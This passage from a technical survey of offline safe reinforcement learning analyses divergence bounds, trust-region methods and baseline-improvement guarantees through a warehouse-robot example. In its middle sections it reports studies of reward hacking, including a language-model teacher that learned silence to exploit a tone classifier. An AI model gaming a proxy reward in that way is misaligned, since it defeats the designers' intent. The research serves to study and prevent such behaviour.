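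Choosing the most ambitious policy that looks safe would favour policies whose risk the records happen to understate. The adjustment and the order of the search are meant to prevent this, and Prinster and colleagues prove that the risk stays within α for finite samples if the procedure meets certain stability conditions. Because the records show where the harm lies, the method can allow a larger β than the general bound. For the half-slow, half-fast policy, which has a ratio of 5.6, the general bound gives a cost of 0.106, but reweighting the records would give an estimate near the true cost of 0.05. In experiments on designing biological molecules, moderate risk control even improved the results, because the program wasted fewer evaluations on designs that could not be made.

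The identity assumes that both policies face the same distribution of situations, but a robot's actions affect its later states. The probability ratios also multiply along a trajectory, so a cap of 2.6 per step lets a particular ten-step sequence of actions become up to about 14,000 times as likely as under the reference policy.

### The bound over many decisions

Guo and colleagues prove a guarantee for whole trajectories as part of the case for their method, DRCORL, which holds a policy near a diffusion model of the data. The argument has three premises:

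1. The expected discounted cost C(π₀) of the reference is within the limit.
2. In every state, the KL divergence between the two policies is at most ε, in both orders.
3. The cost of one step lies between 0 and c_max.

It follows that

C(π) ≤ C(π₀) + (c_max + γ ε_adv) √(2ε) / (1 − γ)².

Here ε_adv compares the two policies state by state. It is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the mean cost advantage A_c^π(s, a) when the reference chooses the action. (The preprint omits the absolute value, but the proof needs it.)

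The proof starts from the *performance difference lemma*, an identity that expresses the gap between two policies' total costs through the advantages of one of them:

C(π₀) − C(π) = E[A_c^π(s, a)] / (1 − γ).

The average is over the states and actions of the reference policy, with later steps discounted. Guo and colleagues first replace the states that π₀ visits with those that π visits. Two policies that differ slightly in every state gradually come to visit different states, and allowing for this loosens the bound by up to 2γ ε_adv/(1 − γ)² times the total variation.

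The proof next bounds the mean advantage within each state. The advantages of π average to zero over π's actions, so their average over the reference's actions equals Σ (π₀(a) − π(a)) Q_c^π(s, a). No action-value exceeds c_max/(1 − γ), so this sum is at most 2c_max/(1 − γ) times the total variation between the two policies. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation by √(ε/2), and adding the two parts of the proof gives the final bound.

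With γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100. The added term is at least 10,000 √(2ε), even in the best case of ε_adv = 0, so it exceeds 100 unless ε is below 0.00005. Above that value, every policy satisfies the bound, so the bound guarantees nothing. In the warehouse, the limit of 0.05 per step corresponds to a discounted cost of 5, and the reference policy's discounted cost is 1.9, so the bound certifies the new policy only if ε is below about 0.00000005 nats.

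The guarantee is weak partly because of how it is proved. Applying the lemma to the reference's advantages instead removes ε_adv and gives a maximum rise of c_max/(1 − γ)² times the total variation, which allows a KL divergence four times as large. But the squared factor has a real cause, since one factor of 1/(1 − γ) counts the steps at which the policies may differ and the other counts how long the effects of a single difference may last.

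Suppose, as an example close to this worst case, that one manoeuvre jams the robot across the aisle, at a cost of 1 on every later step, and that the reference policy performs it once in a million steps. The new policy raises the probability of the manoeuvre by 0.001 at each step. The KL divergence is only about 0.006 nats in any state, yet the robot has a 63 per cent chance of jamming within 1,000 steps, compared with 0.1 per cent under the reference. With γ = 0.99, the expected discounted cost rises from 0.01 to about 9, well over the limit of 5.

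The bound through total variation allows a rise of 10 here, so it is nearly exact. Converting from KL divergence loses the precision. The true total variation is 0.001, but applying Pinsker's inequality to a KL divergence of 0.006 nats shows only that it is below about 0.054.

### Whether training meets the premises

The second premise requires closeness in every state, but training usually controls only an average. DRCORL penalises the KL divergence averaged over recorded states. If junctions make up 1 per cent of the records, the average can be 0.0019 nats when the divergence is 0.19 nats at junctions and zero elsewhere. A policy with that divergence can have a mean cost of 0.127 at junctions, two and a half times the limit. The average excludes states missing from the records, so the policy can do anything in those states without a penalty.

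A penalty for moving away from the safe policy is weaker than a limit on how far the learned policy can move, because a large enough estimated reward can outweigh the penalty. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (2021), a robotics paper about learning with the help of an existing controller, describes the safety guarantees of KL-penalised training as limited.

The appendix to Guo and colleagues' preprint makes a much stronger assumption than the proposition. It requires the logarithm of π(a|s)/π₀(a|s) to stay between −ε and ε for every state and action. A policy meeting this condition would have a total variation distance from π₀ of at most about ε/2, and the improved bound would then be informative for ε up to 0.02. But DRCORL's learned policy is Gaussian, and the ratio between two Gaussians with different centres grows without limit in the tails. The condition can hold only if the actions are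 confined to a fixed range, and even then the proposition does not establish that training keeps the ratio small.

The premise that cost is bounded is easier to meet, but a larger bound, c_max, weakens the guarantee because it multiplies the permitted rise in cost. If a collision costs 1,000 and a scraped shelf costs 1, that multiplier is 1,000. The guarantee also covers only expected cost, so it doesn't ensure that a policy satisfies a hard constraint.

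Even if the behaviour policy is safe, the reference policy may not be, because DRCORL uses a diffusion model trained to imitate the behaviour policy as its reference. The analysis assumes that this imitation is perfect.

### Comparing where the policies go

The jammed robot shows how policies with similar action probabilities can end up in very different states. A measure can take this into account by comparing *occupancy measures*. The occupancy measure μ_π(s, a) is the discounted share of time that policy π spends taking action a in state s:

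μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[Σ γ^t 1{s_t = s, a_t = a}],

where the expression in braces counts as 1 when it is true and 0 otherwise. The average cost per step is the average of c(s, a) over this distribution. The arguments for a single decision therefore apply to the whole trajectory once μ_π and μ_π₀ take the place of π and π₀. A cap of β on the ratio of occupancies multiplies the total cost by at most β, and the rise in cost per step is at most σ_c √χ²(μ_π‖μ_π₀). Neither bound contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)².

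In the jamming example, the new policy spends 9 per cent of its discounted time jammed, compared with 0.01 per cent for the reference. This increase is clear from the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures, which is about 82, but not from the difference between the action probabilities, which is only 0.006 nats.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this measure against a different problem, *reward hacking*. A designer often cannot write down the true reward R, so they use a *proxy* R̃ instead. The proxy agrees reasonably well with R in ordinary behaviour, but a policy trained to maximise it may find unusual behaviour where the two disagree. Laidlaw and colleagues call this reward hacking when the policy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

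Their main theorem assumes that R and R̃ have a correlation r > 0 over the states and actions of the reference. Let ΔR and ΔR̃ be the new policy's gains over the reference in true and proxy reward, each divided by its standard deviation under the reference. For any policy that visits only states and actions that the reference visits,

ΔR ≥ (1/r) [ΔR̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²(μ_π‖μ_π₀))].

The part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward has mean zero and variance 1 − r² under the reference. Moving to a new occupancy measure can shift that mean by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). If the proxy reward rises by more than this, the true reward must have risen too. A policy trained to maximise the right-hand side cannot do worse than the reference, because staying with the reference already gives zero. But it may not do better. Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which a better policy exists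 but no policy raises the right-hand side above zero.

They also prove that penalising divergence between action probabilities can fail to protect true reward. If the penalty is any increasing function of an f-divergence, such as KL, total variation or chi-squared, there is a task in which some policy improves the penalised objective but loses true reward. This does not contradict the bound of Guo and colleagues, because their allowance depends on γ and c_max, whereas here the task can be chosen after the penalty.

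One experiment simulates patients with type 1 diabetes, using a proxy reward that puts too much weight on the price of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's action probabilities, but the patient's glucose level gradually moves far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties on this and four other tasks, with five training runs for each setting. The table gives the median true reward on four of them, where higher is better. The occupancy columns compare states and actions together.

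| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

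Every penalty prevented the collapse seen without one. Penalties on action probabilities did not meaningfully improve on the reference in pandemic or glucose control, whereas occupancy penalties improved on it in all four tasks. In the fifth task, training a language model on a learned model of human preferences, each answer counts as one decision, so the two kinds of penalty coincide. The KL penalty raised the true reward there from 16.37 to 16.81, and the chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94.

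The figures overstate how well all the penalties work, because each comes from the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer could not observe. The case for chi-squared over KL is also weaker than the case for penalizing differences in occupancies rather than actions. When Laidlaw and colleagues compared only the states visited, KL did better than chi-squared in traffic and pandemic control, although KL's traffic results varied enormously between runs.

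*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) later built on the same definition and chi-squared objective. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a largely theoretical 2024 paper by Audrey Huang and colleagues that proposes using chi-squared instead of KL for learning from preferences.

Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence by running both policies and training a network, called a *discriminator*, to tell their states and actions apart. An offline learner cannot run the new policy, so it must estimate from the records where that policy would go. Laidlaw and colleagues regard offline learning as a different problem because its difficulty is missing data rather than a wrong reward. The two problems overlap, however, because a critic that is accurate on common actions and wrong on rare ones behaves much like a proxy reward that fails outside ordinary behaviour.

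### When the reference is an imitation

A policy can be close to a clone of a trusted policy without being close to the trusted policy itself. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) begins with the fact that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose the warehouse's human operators never cut through the marked zone, and a clone trained on their records does so 1 per cent of the time. D_KL(operators‖clone), which imitation training minimises, is only 0.01 nats. A new policy identical to the clone has zero KL divergence from it, but D_KL(new policy‖operators) is infinite because the new policy sometimes cuts through the zone and the operators never do.

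Their main theorem concerns an idealised *Bayesian imitator*, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrator chooses actions. It gives hypotheses with shorter programs more initial weight, then reweights them all by how well they predicted the records. According to the theorem, after an event E occurs for the first time, some policy earns almost the maximum reward while staying within a modest total KL divergence of the imitator, however careful the demonstrator was.

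The proof pairs every hypothesis with a modified copy that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues maximum reward. The copy's program is Δ bits longer, enough to describe the reward function, the event and a target for the reward, so its weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the original. The records contain no example of E, so they provide no evidence for one over the other. When E does happen, the new policy can follow the modified copies. Switching to them adds to its divergence from the reference policy only once, by an amount that depends on Δ and not on how long the behaviour continues.

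More data helps very little. As the data grows, some simple events that had never happened do occur, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that still hasn't happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Using total variation as the measure instead is worse, even with a perfect copy of the trusted policy. A reward-maximising policy under a total-variation limit adds probability only to the actions with the highest estimated value. At the junction, with a limit of 0.05, it shifts as much probability as the limit allows to cutting through, which gives the second policy in the first table.

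Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model, Mixtral. They trained one copy to play a teacher in a written conversation with the original model, which played the student. The teacher was rewarded when a second program classified the student's replies as positive in tone. The network's design kept the teacher's total KL divergence from the original model within a fixed budget over a conversation of 256 tokens (word fragments).

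With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies were scored as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used much of its budget in the first few turns, after which silence was the natural continuation and added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher also became quieter but could not stay completely silent. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat version's in 85 per cent of comparisons and better than the 20-nat version's in 89 per cent. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty turns were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower.

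A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always show a behaviour that the reference shows in only one conversation out of 22,000, since e^10 is about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from the humans who produced the data than from the model that imitated them.

The experiment covers one task with a poor reward function, and Cohen and colleagues say that it does not directly confirm the theorem. The theorem relies on behaviour being simple because it maximises reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. The theorem also describes an ideal reasoner that no one can build, and it shows that a harmful policy exists within the budget, not that training would find it. For offline safe learning, the more practical lesson is to set a budget for the whole trajectory,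 because a limit of 0.006 nats per step allows about 6 nats over 1,000 steps, which was enough to jam the robot.

Other measures applied to the whole conversation would restrain the teacher much more. Making the one-in-22,000 behaviour certain produces a chi-squared divergence of about 22,000, and a ratio cap of 2.6 would allow the behaviour in at most 2.6 conversations out of 22,000. Both measures still compare the policy with the clone rather than with the operators it imitates. If the clone cuts through the zone in 1 per cent of passes and the operators never do, the cap permits the policy to do so in 2.6 per cent.

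Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a different imitator, which keeps all the hypotheses that remain plausible and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose that, at a blocked aisle, one plausible clone waits with probability 0.9 and crosses with probability 0.1, while another waits with probability 0.2 and crosses with probability 0.8. The cautious imitator waits with probability 0.2, crosses with probability 0.1 and asks a human for help with the remaining probability of 0.7.

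As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the demonstrator. The imitator asks for help less often over time, but a robot that must act at once may be unable to wait for an answer. The exact method also cannot be computed, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They suggest approximating it with several separately trained models, but hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the models cover all the plausible hypotheses.

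## Trust regions around a policy, its support or a latent space

Training a policy for higher reward can move it away from a safe reference. A *trust region* limits this movement by confining each update to policies within a fixed distance of a chosen centre. Centring the region on the latest version of the policy limits only the size of each step, while centring it on a fixed safe policy limits how far training can ever move from that policy. Some offline methods use looser boundaries, such as the set of actions that the behaviour policy sometimes takes, or a box in the latent space of a model of safe actions.

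### One constrained update

The best-known trust-region method for problems with a cost limit comes from Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. The method, CPO, centres the region on the current policy π_k. Ideally it would pick the policy with the highest reward among those in the region that meet the cost limit, but nobody knows a candidate's exact reward and cost without running it. CPO therefore works from approximations:

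1. It runs π_k and measures its cost. Let c = C(π_k) − l be the amount by which that cost exceeds the limit, so c is negative for a policy with room to spare.
2. It estimates how reward and cost respond to small changes in the parameters of the policy network. These slopes form two vectors, g for reward and b for cost. A change x then raises reward by about gᵀx and leaves an excess cost of about c + bᵀx.
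3. It approximates the mean KL divergence between the new policy and π_k by ½xᵀHx, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. A linear estimate would be useless here because the divergence and its slope are both zero at x = 0.
4. It maximises gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ, where δ is the radius of the trust region.
5. It checks the proposed step against the recorded trajectories and shortens it until the estimated cost and the KL divergence meet their limits.

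The solution to the fourth step has the form x = t H⁻¹(g − νb), where ν converts cost into units of reward and t sets the length of the update. CPO calculates ν from scratch for every update, whereas a Lagrangian method adjusts its multiplier gradually, so the multiplier can lag behind the policy.

At the warehouse junction, the four action probabilities can serve as the parameters. The formula then adds t π_k(a)[A_r(a) − νA_c(a)] to the probability of each action a. The table shows four updates, starting from the reference policy, with δ = 0.01 and the cost limit of 0.05.

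| Updates | Wait | Slow | Fast | Cut through | Reward | Cost | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.62 | 0.019 | 0 |
| 1 | 44.0% | 42.9% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 0.72 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 38.3% | 45.1% | 14.0% | 2.6% | 0.84 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 32.1% | 47.5% | 17.1% | 3.3% | 0.95 | 0.050 | 0.088 |
| 4 | 26.2% | 50.1% | 20.7% | 2.9% | 1.03 | 0.050 | 0.148 |

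The first two updates are too small to reach the cost limit, so ν is zero, the updates ignore cost, and the robot cuts through the zone more often. The third would exceed the limit without a penalty on cost, so ν rises to 2.1. In the fourth, ν is 3.7 and the robot begins to cut through less often, which frees some of the permitted cost for fast crossings. Further updates would bring ν close to 10, the correct multiplier for this problem.

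Sometimes no policy in the trust region meets the limit. The half-cautious, half-hurried policy from the mixed warehouse records has a cost of 0.14, and the nearest policy within the limit is 0.066 nats away, far outside a radius of 0.01. CPO then ignores reward and spends the whole radius on reducing cost:

x = −√(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b.

Two of these recovery steps bring the cost to 0.097 and then 0.064. A normal update can then reach the cost limit with some of the trust-region radius left to improve the reward. The robot runs the unsafe policies during these recovery steps.

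### What CPO guarantees and why it needs fresh data

Achiam and colleagues first derive an update that provably never lowers reward or breaks the cost limit if training starts from a safe policy. The update penalizes any KL divergence in both the reward and the cost estimate. With a discount factor near 1, these penalties are so large that the policy might barely change, so CPO drops them and relies on the fixed trust-region radius.

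That leaves a possible violation. CPO's cost estimate assumes that the new policy visits the same states as π_k, and the worst error from this assumption gives

C(π_{k+1}) ≤ l + √(2δ) γ ε_c / (1 − γ)².

ε_c is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the mean cost advantage of the new policy's actions, measured against π_k. In the paper's experiments δ was 0.01 and γ was 0.995, which makes the multiplier of ε_c about 5,600. If a step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 200, so with a limit of 10 the bound excludes nothing unless ε_c is below about 0.034. The bound from closeness to cost has the same squared factor and the same weakness.

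The experiments went much better than the bound suggests. Simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle while keeping to a narrower strip, or for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost near its limit through most of training. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region usually met the limit in the end but overshot or overcorrected on the way. Fixed penalties did worse still, and a four-legged robot on the circle task incurred enormous costs with a penalty weight of 1 and never learned to earn reward with a weight of 5.

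CPO's success came partly from a safety margin. In most tasks, Achiam and colleagues increased the cost by a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, then constrained and evaluated this total. Without the margin, the true cost was still close to its limit but generally exceeded it by more.

CPO collected between 50,000 and 100,000 fresh steps for each update. It needs fresh data because the slopes g and b, the matrix H and the excess cost c are all averages over the states that π_k visits. Achiam and colleagues chose these approximations to avoid estimating a policy's cost from another policy's data. An offline learner has suitable data only for the first update, and only if it starts from the behaviour policy.

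Fresh data also keeps errors from accumulating. The bound above starts from l at every update, because CPO has just measured how far π_k is from the limit and can correct any excess. Offline, c must come from the cost critic. Suppose the critic estimates the cost of cutting through as 0.04 instead of 1. The first two updates in the table would be the same, but the third would not penalize cost. It would bring the true cost to 0.057 while the estimate was 0.018, and nothing in the records would correct the estimate.

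### Moving and fixed centres

The last column of the table shows how far a policy drifts from the reference when the trust region is re-centred on the latest policy after each update. Each update stays within about 0.01 nats of the previous policy, but after four updates the policy is 0.148 nats from the reference, about fifteen times as far. As long as the updates move the policy in the same direction, the KL divergence from the starting point grows roughly with the square of the number of updates.

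Pinsker's inequality implies that one update within a KL radius of 0.01 can change the policy by at most √(0.01/2) ≈ 0.071 in total variation. Over fifteen updates, these limits add up to more than 1, the maximum total variation, so the bound no longer rules out any policy.

A fixed centre prevents this. If the robot also had to stay within 0.1 nats of the original reference, it could make the first three updates in the table and only part of the fourth. The moving region would still keep each step small enough for the linear estimates to hold.

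Yang and colleagues combine the two in SPACE, the online method that learns with the help of an existing controller. Besides the trust region around the current policy, it limits the discounted total divergence from a fixed baseline policy π_B:

E[Σ γ^t D_KL(π(·|s_t)‖π_B(·|s_t))] ≤ h.

This treats divergence as a second cost with its own limit over the whole trajectory. With γ = 0.99, a limit of h = 10 allows an average of 0.1 nats per step.

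SPACE enlarges this budget during training, each time by an amount proportional to (C(π_k) − l)². Yang and colleagues prove that a large enough increase makes the region around the baseline overlap the set of policies within the cost limit. They need this result because their baseline may be unsafe. If the baseline is safe, it belongs to both sets, so they overlap at any radius and the only reason to enlarge the budget is to increase reward.

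On a circle task with a poor baseline, SPACE earned 2.3 times as much reward with a growing budget as with a constant one. Yang and colleagues also compared SPACE with methods that subtract a penalty for divergence from the reward. In a simulated racing task, a constant penalty kept pulling the car's policy back towards that of a weak human driver. A penalty that faded during training led to slow progress and more constraint violations than SPACE. With SPACE, the policy first moved closer to the human driver's and later moved away from it.

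A baseline that earned high reward but broke the cost limit sped up SPACE's early rounds. A baseline with almost no cost sped up the later rounds, since the learner could explore around it without reaching the limit. SPACE met the limit with both. The last step of each round prioritizes the cost limit, even if that moves the policy outside the baseline region.

### Staying within the behaviour policy's support

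A fixed KL radius around the behaviour policy limits how much the learner can improve as well as the harm it can do. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the centre of the trust region move and fix only the set of allowed actions. The policy can assign any probability to actions that the behaviour policy takes with positive probability, but must assign zero to all others.

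Their method, STR, starts from the behaviour policy and repeats the update

π_{i+1}(a|s) = π_i(a|s) exp(A_r(s, a)/λ) / Z(s),

where A_r is the estimated reward advantage under π_i and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula has the same form as the one in Safe-Support Q-learning, with the current policy in place of the fixed reference. An action with zero probability therefore stays at zero, and an action with positive probability never quite disappears.

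A neural network will not preserve the zeros exactly, and its small errors would accumulate from one update to the next. STR guards against this by training only on recorded actions. It maximises

E[(π_i(a|s)/π_β(a|s)) exp(A_r(s, a)/λ) log π(a|s)],

where the average is over the states and actions in the data. The ratio π_i/π_β reweights the records so that they stand in for the current policy's own choices. If π_i has begun to favour an unrecorded action, that action never enters the average, and the next policy moves back towards the data.

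The experiments suggest that this anchor is essential offline. Mao and colleagues compared STR with MPO, a method designed for online learning that makes a similar update but imitates actions sampled from the current policy. On six tasks in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, STR scored between 43 and 94, where 100 is roughly expert performance, while MPO scored zero on all six.

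STR's support constraint is looser in practice than in its definition, because STR represents both the behaviour policy and the learned policy as Gaussian distributions, which give every action some positive density. Training on recorded actions keeps the learned policy near the data, but this was not always enough. On a hopping-robot task with a narrow range of expert data, starting from a random policy instead of the estimated behaviour policy led the critic to overestimate values severely.

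#### The improvement claim

Mao and colleagues prove two results. The first assumes exact action-values and finitely many states and actions. Under these assumptions, each update raises the policy's value in at least one state and lowers it in none, until the policy is the best one within the support.

The second result allows for an imperfect critic and needs two assumptions. One is that the critic's network can closely represent every target that its training equation produces. The other is that at no time step does a learned policy visit any state and action more than C times as often as the behaviour policy does on average. Under these assumptions, with high probability,

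R(π_{i+1}) − R(π_i) ≥ gain − (2α/(1 − γ)) [γε_r/(1 − γ) + critic error].

The gain is proportional to the KL divergence between the two policies. Here α is the step size, and ε_r is the reward counterpart of ε_c. The critic error shrinks with more data and more training rounds, and grows with √C.

Mao and colleagues call this "safe policy improvement", a standard term that has nothing to do with harm. The right-hand side can be negative, so the result limits how much *reward* one update can lose. They consider the assumption about C very likely to hold, because the learned policy and the behaviour policy have the same support. In a finite problem, shared support does make C finite, but C can still be large. For example, a robot that always cuts through the zone takes that action a hundred times as often as the reference.

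#### A safe reference without a cost limit

STR has no cost critic and no cost limit. At the junction, with each action's reward as its value and λ = 10, no update moves the policy by more than about 0.01 nats. But the robot cuts through in 20 per cent of passes after ten updates, 78 per cent after twenty and 97 per cent after thirty. The final cost is almost twenty times the limit, even though the behaviour policy was safe and every update was small and kept the policy within the support.

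STR converges to the best policy within the support, which is the one that earns the most reward using only actions found in the records. This policy is safe only if the records contain no harmful actions, as Lim and colleagues assume for Safe-Support Q-learning. For ordinary data, STR needs a separate cost constraint. One could replace A_r in the exponent with A_r − νA_c, as in CPO's update, but ν would then depend on a cost critic that no one can check by running the policy.

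### A model of safe actions

In Latent Safety-Prioritized Constraints (LSPC), Koirala and colleagues use cost estimates to build the region itself. They first train a model to generate mostly low-cost actions. A second network then selects high-reward actions from those the model is most likely to generate.

The generator is a *conditional variational autoencoder* (CVAE), which has two networks linked by a short list of numbers z, called the *latent* code. The encoder q(z|s, a) turns a recorded state and action into a range of likely codes. The decoder p(a|s, z) turns a state and a code back into an action. For the pillar that half the robots pass on the left and half on the right, negative codes might come to mean "left" and positive codes "right".

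Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the recorded action:

log π_β(a|s) ≥ E[log p(a|s, z)] − D_KL(q(z|s, a)‖N(0, 1)).

The first term rewards the decoder for reproducing the action from its code. The second keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve around zero. After training, the user can discard the encoder, draw z from that bell curve and decode it into an action that will resemble those in the data.

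To favour safe actions, Koirala and colleagues weight this objective by exp(−kA_c(s, a)) for each recorded action, with k = 2, so an action with a high cost advantage has little influence on training. They cap the weights at 200. For the driving tasks, they also give zero weight to transitions whose estimated future cost exceeds a small threshold.

At the junction, an ideal model trained with these weights would cut through in 0.14 per cent of passes instead of 1 per cent, and its mean cost would drop from 0.019 to 0.009. On the mixed cautious and hurried records, the same weights would reduce the cost from 0.14 to 0.0501, just over the limit of 0.05. This result is close to the limit by coincidence, since the limit is not in the loss. The cost of the "safe" policy depends on the data, the critic and k.

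### Seeking reward inside a bounded latent space

Once the decoder is trained, LSPC offers two policies. The cautious one, LSPC-S, draws codes at random from near the centre of the bell curve. The other, LSPC-O, has an additional encoder μ(z|s) that chooses a code for each state. With the decoder frozen, Koirala and colleagues train μ to minimise

−E[exp(kA_r(s, a)) log p(a|s, z)], with z drawn from μ(·|s).

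This loss favours codes that decode to recorded actions with a high reward advantage. A squashing function keeps every coordinate of z between −w and w, which limits μ to a box around zero. The usual setting is w = 0.25.

The box acts as a trust region with a fixed centre, but it resembles a support constraint more than a KL limit, because μ can choose any code inside it with near certainty, no matter how rarely the cautious policy would sample that code. The method's safety therefore depends on the box containing no code for a harmful action. Training encourages this, but nothing in the loss guarantees it. Codes far from zero incur a larger penalty and common actions dominate the average, which tends to leave rare actions towards the edges.

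Codes near the centre of the latent space can also decode to unsafe actions. Because the decoder is continuous, some codes between those for "left" and "right" must decode to intermediate steering angles, which lead into the pillar. If negative codes steer to one side and positive codes to the other, these unsafe codes lie around zero, where a tight box keeps the policy.

The width w does not correspond to a fixed share of the model's actions either, because the share depends on how many latent dimensions the decoder uses. In one dimension, a range of ±0.25 holds about 20 per cent of a standard bell curve. LSPC has 32 dimensions, and if the decoder relied on all of them, the box would hold only about 3 parts in 10²³. A decoder for a car with only steering and acceleration probably ignores most of the dimensions, so the real share lies between these two figures and varies with the task.

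#### The theory

Koirala and colleagues bound the cost of the learned policy π in terms of two distances. They assume that D_KL(π‖π_s) ≤ ε₁, where π_s is the safe policy that the CVAE represents, and that D_KL(π_s‖π\*) ≤ ε₂, where π\* is the best policy within the cost limit. Then

C(π) − l ≤ (2c_max/(1 − γ)²) [√(ε₁/2) + √(ε₂/2)].

The proof depends mainly on the second assumption. It never uses the cost of π_s and derives safety from π\*, which meets the limit by definition. Since π\* is unknown, nobody can check how close π_s is to it. The first assumption is also unproven, and no result connects the width of the box with ε₁. Koirala and colleagues leave a bound relating that width to cost for future work.

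They also claim that the possible violation shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, but the argument has a serious gap. It replaces an average over the states that π\* visits with an average over recorded states, on the ground that the ratio between the two state distributions has a mean of one. That does not justify the step, because π and π\* may differ most in states that are rare in the records. The argument therefore ignores the distribution shift that makes offline learning hard. It also assumes that training can minimise the divergence from π\*, which is unknown.

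#### The ablations

The strongest support for LSPC is experimental. Koirala and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time and watched reward and cost:

| Change | Cautious policy (LSPC-S) | Reward-seeking policy (LSPC-O) |
|---|---|---|
| Wider box | Stayed safe | More reward and more cost |
| Weaker preference for low cost (smaller k) | Stayed safe, with more reward | More reward and more cost, sometimes unsafe |
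| Cost critic no longer biased against underestimates | Stayed safe, with more reward | Higher cost |

The changes that were harmless for random codes raised the cost when a network, μ, chose the codes to maximize reward. Koirala and colleagues attribute this to μ exploiting inaccuracies in the decoder, which may turn some codes into unsafe or unfamiliar actions. Random draws seldom produce such codes, but training for reward steers μ toward them. A policy can exploit the critic's errors in the same way, and searching in a latent space adds the decoder as a second imperfect model to exploit.

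The order of the two stages also matters. One experiment put reward first, training the CVAE to produce high-reward actions and the second encoder to select low-cost ones among them. With a tight box, the encoder could barely reduce the cost. A wider box allowed some reduction, but reward fell and the codes moved into regions where the decoder had little training data. Putting safety first also keeps LSPC-S available as a fallback.

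The main control is the width of the box, w, which the user has to choose without a formula. Koirala and colleagues kept w at 0.25 for most tasks but widened it to 0.6 for nearly all of one benchmark family, because the costs there were low enough to trade some safety for reward. They could see this because they could run the policies in simulators. A user with only recorded data would have to judge the width from the cost critic, or start with a narrow box and widen it during supervised trials.

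## Guarantees of doing no worse than the reference policy

Trust regions limit how far a policy moves from its reference, but users mainly want to know whether the new policy will do worse than the old one. Some methods guarantee this directly. Researchers use the word "safe" for two such guarantees:

- *Safe policy improvement* usually means that, with high probability, the new policy earns at least as much expected reward as the reference, less a small tolerance ζ.
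- A guarantee on cost means that the new policy's expected cost exceeds the reference's by at most a small amount. If the reference is well within the cost limit, the new policy is too.

Neither guarantee implies the other. At the warehouse junction, always cutting through the zone raises the reward from 0.62 to 4 but also raises the cost from 0.019 to 1. Always waiting reduces the cost to 0 but also reduces the reward to 0. Always crossing slowly satisfies both guarantees.

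Matching the reference's cost can be much stricter than meeting the limit. The best policy with a cost no higher than the reference's 0.019 crosses slowly 81 per cent of the time and fast 19 per cent, for a reward of 1.19. A policy that only had to meet the limit of 0.05 could reach a reward of 1.5.

### Copying the reference where data are scarce

The best-known method for the guarantee on reward comes from Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. The method, SPIBB, calls the reference policy the baseline. Its theory assumes that the learner knows the baseline's action probabilities and that the baseline collected the data. It works as follows:

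1. Count how often each pair of state and action appears in the records.
2. Mark every pair with fewer than N records as uncertain.
3. Build a model of the environment from the recorded rewards and the frequencies of the recorded transitions.
4. In each state, copy the baseline's probability for every uncertain action. Give all the remaining probability to whichever other action has the highest value in the model.
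5. Recalculate the values under the new policy and repeat the fourth step until the policy stops changing.

"Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline. It has nothing to do with the bootstrapping that trains a critic.

The table applies SPIBB to the junction with N = 20, assuming that the estimated rewards are accurate.

| Recorded passes | Uncertain actions | New policy | Reward | Cost |
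|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Fast, cut through | 90% slow, 9% fast, 1% cut through | 1.12 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | Cut through | 99% fast, 1% cut through | 2.02 | 0.109 |
| 3,000 | None | 100% cut through | 4.00 | 1.000 |

The reward guarantee holds in every row, but the cost rises to twenty times the limit as the dataset grows, because SPIBB has no information about cost. With 200 passes, the cost stays at the reference's level only because the harmful actions happen to be the rare ones. A designer could subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward, but a large enough gain in reward could still outweigh a rise in cost.

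### How much data the guarantee needs

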